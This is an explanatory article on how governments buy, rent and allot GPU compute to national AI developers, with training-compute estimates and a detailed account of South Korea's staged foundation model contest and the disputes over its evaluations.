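# Government allocation of GPU compute to national AI developers

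## Why GPU clusters limit who can train large models, and how governments supply them

Governments allocate GPU compute by buying, renting, building or subsidising AI chips with public money and deciding which developers may use them. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip used to train most large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the most common ones, and its successive products include the H100, H200, B200, B300 and Vera Rubin. South Korea, Japan, India, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada all have such programmes. Most of them hope to get a domestic foundation model, a large general model that firms and ministries can adapt to many uses.

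Government compute programmes respond to a scarcity of AI computing power outside the United States and China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Their employer, the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that five American companies held around 71% of the total at the end of 2025. The largest data center it knows of, an Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 GPUs and a capital cost of $35 billion. Few governments spend on that scale. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, attributes roughly 90% of disclosed public investment to ten countries. Outside the top tier, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million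 dollars.

### Why one run needs many linked GPUs

Training consists of repeated passes. In each pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to improve the predictions. Each pass starts from the parameters the previous pass produced, so developers cannot run passes in parallel and can only divide the work within each one. They divide it across a GPU cluster, a group of many GPUs joined by fast networking that work on one training run.

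The mobile operator SK Telecom built A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, under the rules of South Korea's foundation model contest. Its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes storing each parameter in four bytes, its latest computed change (the gradient) in another four, and two running averages in two bytes each. At 12 bytes per parameter, the total is about 6.2 terabytes. An H200 GPU has 140 gigabytes of memory, so storing these values alone would fill about 45 of them. Time is a much harder constraint than memory, because a single H200 would have needed about 200 years to train the model at the best speed SK Telecom measured. The company started with 1,024 H200s, increased to 1,536 after several days, and finished in about 73 days.

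Those GPUs had to exchange data constantly. SK Telecom split the model's layers into 16 groups and placed each group on different GPUs, which passed their results to the GPUs holding the next group. The run processed more than 120,000 batches, each in less than a minute, and batch size grew to about 75 million tokens. After each batch, the copies of the model across the cluster had to combine their gradients before any of them could continue.

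SK Telecom's tuning of A.X K1 shows how much the links between GPUs affect training speed. A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its main layers contains 192 small networks called experts, and a router sends every token to only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. SK Telecom's baseline spread the experts across groups of 32 GPUs, and each GPU performed about 95 trillion operations a second. The company then changed how the work was divided, using groups of eight and splitting the layers into more successive stages, and the same GPUs reached 261 trillion each, nearly three times the baseline. A standard server holds eight H200s, and the links are fastest within a server. SK Telecom attributes the limit mainly to network communication in its own cloud environment, and other clusters may well perform better.

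Training is much slower on GPUs scattered across many sites. A full set of gradients for A.X K1 is about two terabytes, which would take 28 minutes to send over a good office connection of ten gigabits a second. The actual run processed a whole batch in less than a minute. Engineers can compress the traffic or exchange updates less often, and Epoch AI mentions spreading a run over several clusters as one way for developers to keep scaling up training. But that approach joins a few large clusters over dedicated lines, so it does not help a ministry that has split 1,000 GPUs among 125 universities, eight to each. The universities can use those GPUs to run experiments, adapt existing models and serve users, but cannot combine them for one large training run.

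Training for longer does little to make up for a shortage of GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Many developers keep the number secret, so outsiders estimate it. One method counts operations from the size of the model and its data:

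training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the loop above. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and in about four more operations when the software works out the changes. In a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count, meaning those that actually process a given token, because the other experts sit idle. A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters out of its 519 billion, and SK Telecom gives its training data as about 10 trillion tokens:

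6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ GPUs × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H200 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual measure. No training run gets near the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. SK Telecom planned for 384 trillion a second, or 39% of peak, on 1,024 GPUs for 75 days, a total of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. When its engineers profiled the system at scale, it fell short of that speed, so the company added 512 GPUs. The best speed in its report is 302 trillion a second, or 31% of peak. At that speed, 1,536 GPUs running for nearly all of the 73 days of training would perform about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

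The hardware estimate is about one and a half times the operation count. One would expect it to be higher, because it assumes the best measured speed on every day of the run, with no restarts or slow phases, while the operation count leaves out some real work, such as comparing tokens with one another across long texts and repeating calculations to save memory. The three training stages in the report also add up to 9.3 trillion tokens rather than 10, which would widen the gap a little. Operation counting is the preferred method in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, when the details are public, because hardware estimates require a guess about the share of peak speed the chips reached. The two figures for A.X K1 agree well by the standard of Epoch AI's error bands, which are a factor of three either way even for estimates marked "confident" and a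 factor of 31 for speculative ones.

Dividing the operation count by the GPU time shows that SK Telecom's H200s did useful computation at about 21% of their peak rate, roughly half of what the company had planned.

### What 1,000 GPUs can train in six months

Suppose a government gives one developer 1,000 B200s for half a year, or 15.8 million seconds. A B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of peak, a common assumption, the sum is

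1,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (15.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is probably generous. SK Telecom trained its next model, A.X K2, on B200s. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 512 GPUs, a timeline of about 70 days, 33 billion active parameters and about 8.2 trillion tokens in pre-training, the main phase of training. These figures imply 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 23% of the GPUs' peak speed if the run took as long as planned. At that share of peak, the 1,000 GPUs would yield 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the nominal peak, but when SK Telecom introduced it for A.X K1, actual speed rose by only about a tenth. The company also had roughly 16 trillion tokens of candidate text for A.X K2 but used about half, because its compute and schedule allowed no more.

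A budget of 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been respectable in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10²⁵. The newest published estimate for a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's figures. That is between 65 and 115 times what the 1,000 B200s could do. To match it in six months, a government would need roughly 66,000 B200s at 40% of peak, or about 114,000 at SK Telecom's rate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). His figure is consistent with the estimate, though Epoch AI may have based its estimate on his statement.

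Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if a parliament funds a cluster today and it opens in two years, frontier models will by then take about 25 times as much compute to train.

Anthropic's account of its own training is a serious reason to think the gap is smaller than this. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. A ceiling of 10²⁶ is only seven to twelve times the budget of the 1,000 B200s. However, Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, as Vladimir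 Nesov pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong forum, under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). McCandlish also said that Anthropic considers its training more efficient than its competitors', and a national developer doesn't get those methods along with its chips. All these figures also leave out the experiments and abandoned runs that came before the finished models, which a developer with a fixed allotment (the GPUs, or GPU hours, that a government gives it for a set period) has to fit into the same months.

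By published estimates, 1,000 GPUs are therefore too few to train a frontier-scale model, one trained with about as much compute as the strongest models of its time. They can train a competent model like those that led the field a few years ago, and better algorithms can make it much stronger than those older models with the same amount of compute.

### How a state can supply compute

Researchers call the use of computing power to steer AI development *compute governance*. Chips suit this purpose because officials can count them and because a GPU in use for one developer's run is unavailable for another's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes three capacities that compute can strengthen: visibility (knowing who is developing what), allocation (steering AI development by shifting capabilities between developers), and enforcement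 of norms and laws. These capacities overlap. An agency that withholds GPUs from a developer for breaking its rules is both allocating and enforcing, and it needs visibility to know whether developers are using its GPUs as intended. Most national GPU programmes use allocation to add capability at home, not to deny it to anyone. McCandlish's point about algorithms also applies here. The more progress depends on methods, the less control a government has through distributing chips.

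Governments state fairly similar aims. CNAS groups them into security (protecting sensitive data, and assured access for defence and intelligence), economic growth, culture (models that reflect local languages and norms) and autonomy from the United States or China. SK Telecom similarly presents A.X K1 as a model that understands Korean language and culture and reduces reliance on foreign systems. In 59% of the projects that CNAS tracks, the state is paying for infrastructure such as data centers, GPU clusters or access to them. Governments announced more such projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

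The forms of supply differ in who ends up owning the machines and who decides on the users.

| What the state does | Who owns the machines | Who chooses the users |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a supercomputer | A public body | The public body, usually through applications |
| Rents GPUs and lends them out | A cloud company | The ministry or agency that pays the rent |
| Subsidises the hourly price | Cloud companies | An agency decides who qualifies; the developer then buys hours |
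| Gives money tied to compute | The developer or its cloud company | An agency picks the developer, which picks its own supplier |
| Takes equity | The company in which the state invests, or its supplier | The state picks the company; its management then decides |

A public supercomputer gives the state the most control but the least flexibility. France's Adastra2 is a small example from the CNAS index. The state computing agency GENCI owns it, a public center in Montpellier hosts it, and academic and industrial researchers apply for time through a national allocation system. The whole machine, including its 112 AMD chips, cost €25 million. Owners keep such machines for years, while the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, and they usually have to serve many users at once.

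Renting GPUs is quicker than buying them, and an agency can move rented GPUs from one developer to another, but the government has no hardware left when the lease ends. Abu Dhabi has taken a partly similar approach for its own administration. Its Department of Government Enablement sponsors a cloud of more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs from the same generation as the B200, operated by the American company Oracle. South Korea has also bought GPUs outright since 2025, and lends them to firms, universities and ministries from a government pool.

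With an hourly subsidy, as in India, the state runs no machines. Developers pay part of the price, which gives them a reason not to leave GPUs idle. But a large training run needs many linked GPUs at once, so a subsidy for a million GPU hours is of little use to a developer of large models if no provider has 1,000 linked GPUs free in the same months. Grants that must be spent on compute leave developers to find their own cluster, so they can choose the best one and decide when to use it, but the state gives up most of its control over the hardware.

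Of the forms of public support, equity commits the state most to a single company. The state shares in the company's gains and losses, and has a say as a shareholder for longer than it would under a lease or grant. It can invest in an existing developer or in a special purpose company, which public and private shareholders set up for a single project. The special purpose company may also own the data center. South Korea plans to put about 4.7 trillion won of public equity into a developer or consortium from 2027.

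However a government supplies compute, the size of each allotment matters as much as the size of the programme. The 1,000 B200s in the example provide 4.4 million GPU hours over six months. A developer given all of them could train a model with at least four times the compute used for A.X K1. If the same agency gave ten GPUs each to 100 developers, it would spend the same amount, but each developer could train a model with only around a twentieth of A.X K1's compute.

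## South Korea's foundation model contest: GPUs awarded and withdrawn in stages

South Korea began with a knockout contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model project. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) supports several teams at once, compares their models about every six months and eliminates the weakest until two teams remain. Eliminated teams lose their GPU allotments, and the remaining teams get larger ones. Officials don't have to guess at the outset which developer is best, but until the field narrows they have to divide a fairly small number of GPUs among several teams that all want to do large training runs.

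### From 15 applicants to five teams

MSIT opened the contest in June 2025 and took applications for about a month, according to Asia Economy's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. Teams could propose their own methods, but each had to include university students and aim for at least 95% of the performance of global models released in the previous six months. The target therefore moves as new models come out.

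Fifteen consortia applied, ten passed the document review, and MSIT chose five in August (Kan, Wang and Patel, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, 2026). Two of the five, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, belong to chaebol, large business groups whose affiliates can share money, customers and data centers. Naver Cloud is the cloud and AI arm of Naver, which runs the country's best-known web portal. NC AI grew out of a games company, and Upstage is a startup that makes a family of language models called Solar. All five brought partners. SK Telecom's included the game developer Krafton and the chip designer Rebellions. Kakao and KT, both far larger than Upstage, failed to get in, as did Motif Technologies, a startup that returned to the contest six months later.

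MSIT offered help with data, hiring and GPUs, and all five teams asked for data. Asia Economy reported that the ministry would spend 10 billion won on datasets for all the teams to share and 20 billion won on broadcast video, and give each team another 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. Only Upstage asked for hiring money, which pays the salaries and research costs of researchers it recruits from abroad. The teams also received the title "K-AI Company", and MSIT promised to promote their models in government, defence and industry. For a company with its own GPUs, the promised promotion may well have been worth more than the rest of the package.

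The Korea Times' report *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* put the total support at 200 billion won, or roughly $140 million. Most of it probably went to GPUs. In April 2025, a joint plan by several ministries, 관계부처 합동's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), set aside 157.6 billion won to rent 2,000 advanced GPUs for the project, then called WBL. Together with the 44 billion won for data, this comes to about 200 billion won. Kan and his co-authors give a much higher total of around $350 million, presumably because they include the later stages.

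### SK Telecom and Naver Cloud supply their rivals

MSIT rented the GPUs from two private companies, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which won a tender that opened in May 2025, before the contest. The tender caused a dispute over security certification. Earlier GPU tenders had been open only to companies with a government security certificate for cloud providers, but this one also accepted bidders with an equivalent security plan. SK Telecom, which had no certificate and had suffered a serious hack that year, came first in the bidding to supply 1,000 B200s. RCR Wireless' *SK Telecom wins government AI bid in Korea* quotes a cloud provider's complaint that companies which had paid for certification now felt penalised. A ministry official denied any preferential treatment and pointed out that SK Telecom had already ordered the chips.

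The ministry then lent the rented GPUs to Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research. Each was to receive either 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s. The two options have similar peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for the B200s and 1.0 × 10¹⁸ for the H100s. SK Telecom's new cluster, Haein, links more than 1,000 B200s, enough for two allotments of 512. If the third allotment consisted of Naver Cloud's H100s, the total would be 2,048 GPUs, close to the 2,000 in the April plan.

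The state paid SK Telecom and Naver Cloud to lease it GPUs for the other three contestants, but gave the two companies none for their own models. Under the 2025 terms, they would become eligible in the second half of 2026, after those leases had ended.

This was a reasonable deal for the suppliers. MSIT budgeted 31 billion won to rent 1,000 GPUs for one team in the second half of 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*. That is about 170 million won a day over six months. In Asia Economy's *SKT's 100 Million KRW-a-Day GPU Push... AI Focused on Practicality*, Taeyoon Kim, who runs SK Telecom's model development, said that the GPUs for building a model can cost up to 100 million won a day. The rent was revenue, from which the suppliers had to pay for chips, electricity and staff. Still, it gave SK Telecom a large customer for Haein from the start, and the company keeps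 the machines when the lease ends. SK Telecom also had enough GPUs for its own team. Kim listed 1,500 older A100s and a newer H100 cluster, and the company eventually trained A.X K1 on up to 1,536 H200s, more than any of its customers in the contest received.

The three borrowers did not have to pay for their clusters, but they depended on competitors to keep them running. MSIT postponed the first evaluation from December 2025 to January 2026 because of problems running the GPUs. Some teams reportedly could not get the machines from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud to run at their full specifications, which slowed development, according to The Korea Times' *Gov’t to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project* (2025). The ministry called such problems normal in the early stages of working with large clusters.

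The ministry's explanation is plausible. SK Telecom's own H200s also ran slower than its engineers had planned, so slow GPUs are weak evidence that a supplier neglected its rivals. But the arrangement was still unequal, because the postponement gave all five teams the same extra weeks, including the two that controlled their own hardware. A borrower that had lost a month to faulty GPUs therefore didn't regain that time relative to its suppliers. A lost month matters because the contest's first stage lasted only about five months and a single run like A.X K1's takes 73 days.

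### The first elimination and the Qwen encoders

At the end of December the teams presented their models: LG's K-EXAONE, SK Telecom's A.X K1, Upstage's Solar Open, NC AI's VAETKI and Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X OMNI, which handles text, images and audio. The evaluation allotted 40 points to benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), 35 to outside experts' opinions and 25 to users' experience. Some benchmarks were common to all teams and others were specific to one team, by agreement, because the teams had chosen different goals.

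MSIT announced the results on January 15, 2026. Asia Economy's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100 and that the five teams averaged 79.7. The ministry kept the other teams' scores secret to protect the companies. It had planned to drop one team but dropped two. It eliminated NC AI because of its score. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to continue, but MSIT disqualified it because part of its model came from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

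The part in question was a pair of encoders, one for video and one for audio. A language model works on sequences of numbers that stand for pieces of text, so it can't take in a photograph or a recording directly. An encoder is a separate, usually smaller neural network that converts the image or sound into numbers the language model can use. Naver Cloud took both encoders from Qwen with their weights (parameters) already trained, and kept those weights fixed during its own training. The company disclosed this in its technical report.

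MSIT required teams to develop their models "from scratch". Ryu Je-myeong, the vice minister in charge, explained at the January briefing (transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*, 2026) that teams may use open-source designs, which the ministry encourages, but must start with freshly initialised weights and form the final ones through their own training. The reasoning is that existing weights contain the results of somebody else's data, compute and experiments. Copying them gives a team a working part without teaching it how to make one, which it would still have to learn if it copied only the design.

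Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system. MSIT did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun.

Accounts differ on whether Naver Cloud could have known the rule. MSIT says that the contest guidelines contained relevant wording and examples, that officials had explained the concept at information sessions, and that Naver Cloud never asked about encoders. Kan and colleagues write that the government was at first unclear about what teams could take from open source, and decided only after the submissions that even auxiliary components needed freshly trained weights. The general principle was public. When MSIT announced the five teams, Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research* reported that all of them had committed to working from scratch.

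It was much less clear how the principle applied to an attached encoder, as the ministry's response suggests. To avoid confusion in the second stage, Ryu promised more specific standards, including scores that vary with how much of the training a team has done itself. With such scoring, Naver Cloud might have lost a few points instead of being eliminated. It had disclosed the encoder in its technical report, which suggests a misjudgement more than an attempt to cheat. MSIT probably had grounds to mark Naver Cloud down, but it had given the teams little warning that a borrowed encoder would mean disqualification.

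Evaluators also criticised Upstage and SK Telecom for how they had credited open-source work. According to Asia Economy's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), both stayed in the contest because MSIT treated this as an ethical issue rather than a technical failing.

Of the two losing teams, only NC AI had to return borrowed GPUs. Naver Cloud had received none from the contest, so it lost only its title, its place in the final stages, and the prospect of a GPU allotment later in 2026.

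### An extra call for a fourth team

Dropping two teams at once left MSIT with rented GPUs that no team was using. To avoid spending public money on idle machines, it decided to recruit a replacement team and let the three remaining teams start the second stage immediately. Any consortium could apply, including the ones that had just lost, and Ryu said first-round results would not count against them.

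Within days, Naver Cloud, Kakao and NC AI had all said they were not considering a second attempt, and many in the industry thought the benefits too small for the risks, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). For a company like Naver, which has its own data centers, the harm from a second public defeat could easily outweigh the savings from half a year of free GPUs.

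When the call closed on February 12, only two consortia had applied, led by the startups Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs. MSIT chose Motif by a narrow margin. According to Digital Today's *Motif Technologies joins Korea's indigenous AI foundation model project*, evaluators liked that Motif had designed many core components itself and had trained its own models for text, images and video. Motif got 768 B200s, 1.75 billion won for its own datasets and access to the shared data.

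To make the comparison fair, MSIT gave the late entrant as much development time as the three existing teams. The existing teams had from January to June and the newcomer from February to July, and MSIT planned to evaluate all four in early August, according to Asia Economy's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*. In January, the ministry had expected to finish this evaluation in June or July.

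### A thousand GPUs each, at about 9,100 won an hour

On August 18, 2026, MSIT dropped Motif, despite its having the best score on the main international benchmark, and sent LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage through to the third stage. Each team's allotment rose to about 1,000 B200s. Choi Dong-won, the ministry official responsible for AI infrastructure, valued this at around 40 billion won per team and 120 billion won in all, assuming six months' rent, as 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, reported. Six months is about 182.5 days, so the implied price is

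40,000,000,000 won ÷ (1,000 GPUs × 182.5 days × 24 hours) ≈ 9,100 won per GPU hour

or roughly $6.80 at the exchange rate of autumn 2026. Both inputs are round numbers, so the result could easily be off by several hundred won. It is also the price of an hour in which a GPU is available to a team, whether or not the team is using it.

The budget in the April 2025 plan comes to 78.8 million won per GPU, or about 9,000 won an hour if the ministries meant that to cover a year. The 31 billion won for one team in late 2025 implies a lower price, about 7,100 won an hour if it covered a full six months. However, that sum may have been for H100s, which have less than half the peak speed of a B200.

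A third-stage allotment provides much more compute than the teams had been using to train one model. SK Telecom planned to train its second contest model, A.X K2, on 512 B200s for about 70 days. That is 860,000 GPU hours, worth 7.8 billion won at 9,100 won an hour, or about a fifth of the allotment. A team could use the rest for experiments and a larger run.

An allotment of 1,000 B200s for six months yields 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as calculated earlier. The contest funds three such allotments at once. If one team had all 3,000 GPUs and could link them, it could reach 2.4 to 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still only a fortieth to a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Dividing the GPUs therefore leaves each finalist with a third of the compute, but most of the gap to the frontier is due to the size of the programme.

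MSIT officials said in August that they would rather concentrate GPUs on a single large model than keep distributing them, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). This preference led to the Frontier AI project planned for 2027, but the ministry still kept the third stage of the contest.

| Stage | Teams | GPUs per supported team | Teams dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (August 2025 to January 2026) | LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, Upstage | 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s; none for SK Telecom and Naver Cloud | NC AI, Naver Cloud |
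| Second (January to August 2026) | LG AI Research, Motif, SK Telecom, Upstage | 768 B200s | Motif |
| Third (from August 2026) | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | About 1,000 B200s | One, due in February 2027 |

News reports conflict on when the final two will be chosen. In 2025 the choice was planned for the first half of 2027. In January 2026 Ryu said it would come at the end of 2026, and Herald Economy's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) still gave that date in August. But on the day of the August results, 박 (2026) wrote in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* that it would come early in 2027. The date to use is the most recent one, February 2027, which MSIT confirmed in October, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. It also fits the schedule, because the extra call pushed the second evaluation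 into August and the third-stage GPU allocation lasts six months. It is uncertain whether the two winners will get all the support that MSIT originally promised for 2027.

### Naver Cloud gets GPUs after all

Naver Cloud won a project in another state programme after its disqualification. On September 3, 2026, MSIT chose a consortium led by the company to build a foundation model for cybersecurity. The only other bidder was a consortium led by SK Telecom, which was still in the main contest. The ministry praised the breadth of Naver Cloud's partnership, its technology and its development strategy, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

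The award is for up to 256 B200s over ten months, or at most 1.9 million GPU hours. At the third-stage price, that maximum is worth about 17 billion won, a little over two-fifths of what each team in the main contest receives. Within the consortium, Naver Cloud plans to use 4,000 B200s of its own, and LG is to add 256 H200s. If they deploy all of these, the state will supply less than 6% of the project's GPUs.

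Access to data and users probably matters more here. The consortium has 32 members, including a nuclear power operator and the Financial Security Institute, and it plans to train on about 830 terabytes of data, some of it from operators of critical infrastructure. It will build two models, one for defence based on Naver's HyperCLOVA X and one for attack techniques based on LG's EXAONE. LG was therefore working with Naver Cloud against SK Telecom for one government award while competing with SK Telecom and Upstage for another.

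## Motif Technologies: a startup with the best benchmark score that lost its place

Motif Technologies, the startup that joined the contest through the extra call, built the model that scored highest of the four on the main international benchmark, but came last in the ministry's August 2026 evaluation. Critics took this as a sign that a developer without a conglomerate behind it can't win public GPUs on model quality alone, though the scores only partly support that view.

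Motif split off in February 2025 from Moreh, which makes software for running AI on GPU clusters. Researchers from Seoul National University who had built a supercomputer founded Moreh in 2020, and KT and the American chip designer AMD later invested in it (안, 2026, *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*). Motif has 31 employees, 14 of whom work on models, according to an interview with its chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan (서, 2026, *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프…"내년 1분기부터 수익 창출*). It had raised only $17 million by September 2026, according to Kan and colleagues.

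The state supplied GPUs that Motif could not have afforded. The company used its contest allotment of 768 B200s to build Motif 3, a model with 314 billion parameters, in about five months, or roughly 2.8 million GPU hours. At the third-stage price of 9,100 won an hour, those hours would be worth about 25 billion won ($19 million), slightly more than investors had put into the company since it was founded. Kan and colleagues estimate the compute for Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million, which implies a lower price per GPU hour.

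### What the evaluation measured

MSIT kept the first stage's point split (40 for benchmarks, 35 for experts and 25 for users) but changed much of how the points were awarded.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. Artificial Analysis is a private company in San Francisco that runs every test itself instead of relying on developers' results. Its index combines nine tests. Agent tasks (multi-step jobs in which the model uses tools) make up 34% of the index, coding and scientific reasoning 24% each, and general ability 18%. *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026) notes that all nine tests are in English. The other 15 points came from a Korean benchmark by the National Information Society Agency (NIA). This benchmark covers mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, the Korean language and instruction following.

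Ten outside experts, five of them academics, read the teams' documents and questioned them. They could give up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the effect on the wider industry and plans to contribute to it, according to *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif's Rejection* (Kim, 2026). For each team, the ministry dropped the highest and lowest marks and averaged the rest.

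Two groups of users then tried the models and rated each from 1 to 5. Ratings from 49 heads of AI startups accounted for 15 points, and ratings from 185 members of the public accounted for the other 10.

The index scores reported in Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, rank the teams very differently from the final totals in Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*.

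| Team | Artificial Analysis index | Final total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 |

Motif's score of 47 was the tenth-best in the world and the best from any country other than the United States and China. But Motif came last in every other part of the evaluation. The table below compares the scores 이 lists for Motif with the average of the three teams that advanced, calculated from the four-team averages in 안's column.

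| Part | Points available | Motif | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 | 8.7 | +3.2 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 12.7 | 13.2 | −0.5 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.3 | −2.2 |
| Startup heads | 15 | 8.4 | 11.2 | −2.8 |
| Public | 10 | 5.7 | 7.5 | −1.8 |

### How a 16-point lead became four points

Motif complained that its lead of 16 index points over LG AI Research had shrunk to about four in the evaluation. The arithmetic behind this is simple. The index runs to 100 and the ministry allowed 25 points for it, so each index point was worth a quarter of a point. Motif's unrounded index score was 47.4, according to 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, which gives

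47.4 × 25 ÷ 100 ≈ 11.9 points

이, who teaches at Gachon University, defends the smaller gap as a sensible correction because nobody knows quite what a given difference in index points means in practice. The published scores suggest that the ministry made no such correction and only multiplied the index scores by a quarter. Motif was hurt by the choice to measure everyone against a perfect 100. The tenth-best model in the world got less than half of the available points, while all four teams got at least 12.7 out of 15 on the easier NIA benchmark, which barely separated them.

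Other ways of converting index scores to points would have been just as defensible. If the ministry had given the leader on the index all 25 points and scaled the others to match, Motif would have led LG by about 8.5 points on that part instead of four. Motif finished only 3.2 points behind LG overall, so LG would have been eliminated instead. But if the ministry had scaled every part this way, the two would have finished within a point of each other, probably with LG ahead. With a result this close, the final ranking is weak evidence that LG's entry was better than Motif's.

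### Whether the criteria favoured large firms

The largest item in the expert evaluation, at 15 points, was a team's effect on the wider industry. SK Telecom can offer a model to its mobile subscribers, and LG can put one in its appliances and affiliated companies, but a startup with 31 people can do neither. Kan and colleagues call the expert criteria opaque and argue that some of them clearly favour companies like these two. They also heard that reviewers worried about Motif's technology going abroad through foreign investors, which they find puzzling because the contest requires teams to publish their technology anyway. *Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement* (Kim, 2026) reports that Motif itself says experts asked whether foreign investors held voting shares in the company, and that it wanted to know how the answer had affected its score.

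The ministry made one allowance for Motif's late entry. It judged the established teams on the use of their contest models and derivatives, but for Motif it also counted the use of earlier models.

The main evidence against a simple bias towards conglomerates is that Upstage, also a startup, finished second. The published totals and averages imply that the experts gave it about 29 points, almost the same as SK Telecom and LG. But Upstage had worked hard to gain the kind of reach a conglomerate has. In May 2026 it signed a contract to buy the operator of Daum, a large Korean web portal, from Kakao. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, reports that the ministry singled out for praise the link with Daum and Upstage's work with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. 안 thinks the main motive for the purchase was probably to prepare for a stock market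 listing, but observes that it also earned Upstage credit in the evaluation. He worries that a channel a company has bought counts the same under the criteria as one that chose its model freely, although a free choice is much better evidence that the model is useful.

The expert criteria seem to have favoured access to customers, which large firms have by default and a well-funded startup can buy. Motif had neither the customers nor the money, but this disadvantage didn't decide the result. Even if the experts had given Motif 29.5 points, the highest mark they gave anyone, it would have gained only 2.4 points and still come last.

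The user tests mattered more. With an average user score, Motif would have gained 4.6 points and finished second. Without user tests, it would have beaten LG by about a point and a half. Kan and colleagues object that the tests weren't blind, so users may have preferred the companies they knew. 이 (2026) reports in *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* that MSIT considered blind testing but decided it would not work well, because a user can identify a model from its answers to a few prompts. This is a poor reason for showing everyone the names. Some testers would have tried to identify the models, but most of the 185 members of the public probably would not have. An anonymous member of a competing consortium also told 이 that a blind test might have been better.

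Brand names probably don't explain most of the gap, though. Upstage is better known than Motif but not nearly as famous as LG or SK Telecom, and the published figures imply that users gave it about 18 points out of 25, compared with 19 for each of the two conglomerates and 14 for Motif. The startup heads, who presumably knew more about the companies, rated Motif no higher than the public did. If the ministry converted the ratings proportionally, both groups gave Motif about 2.8 out of 5 and the other teams about 3.7.

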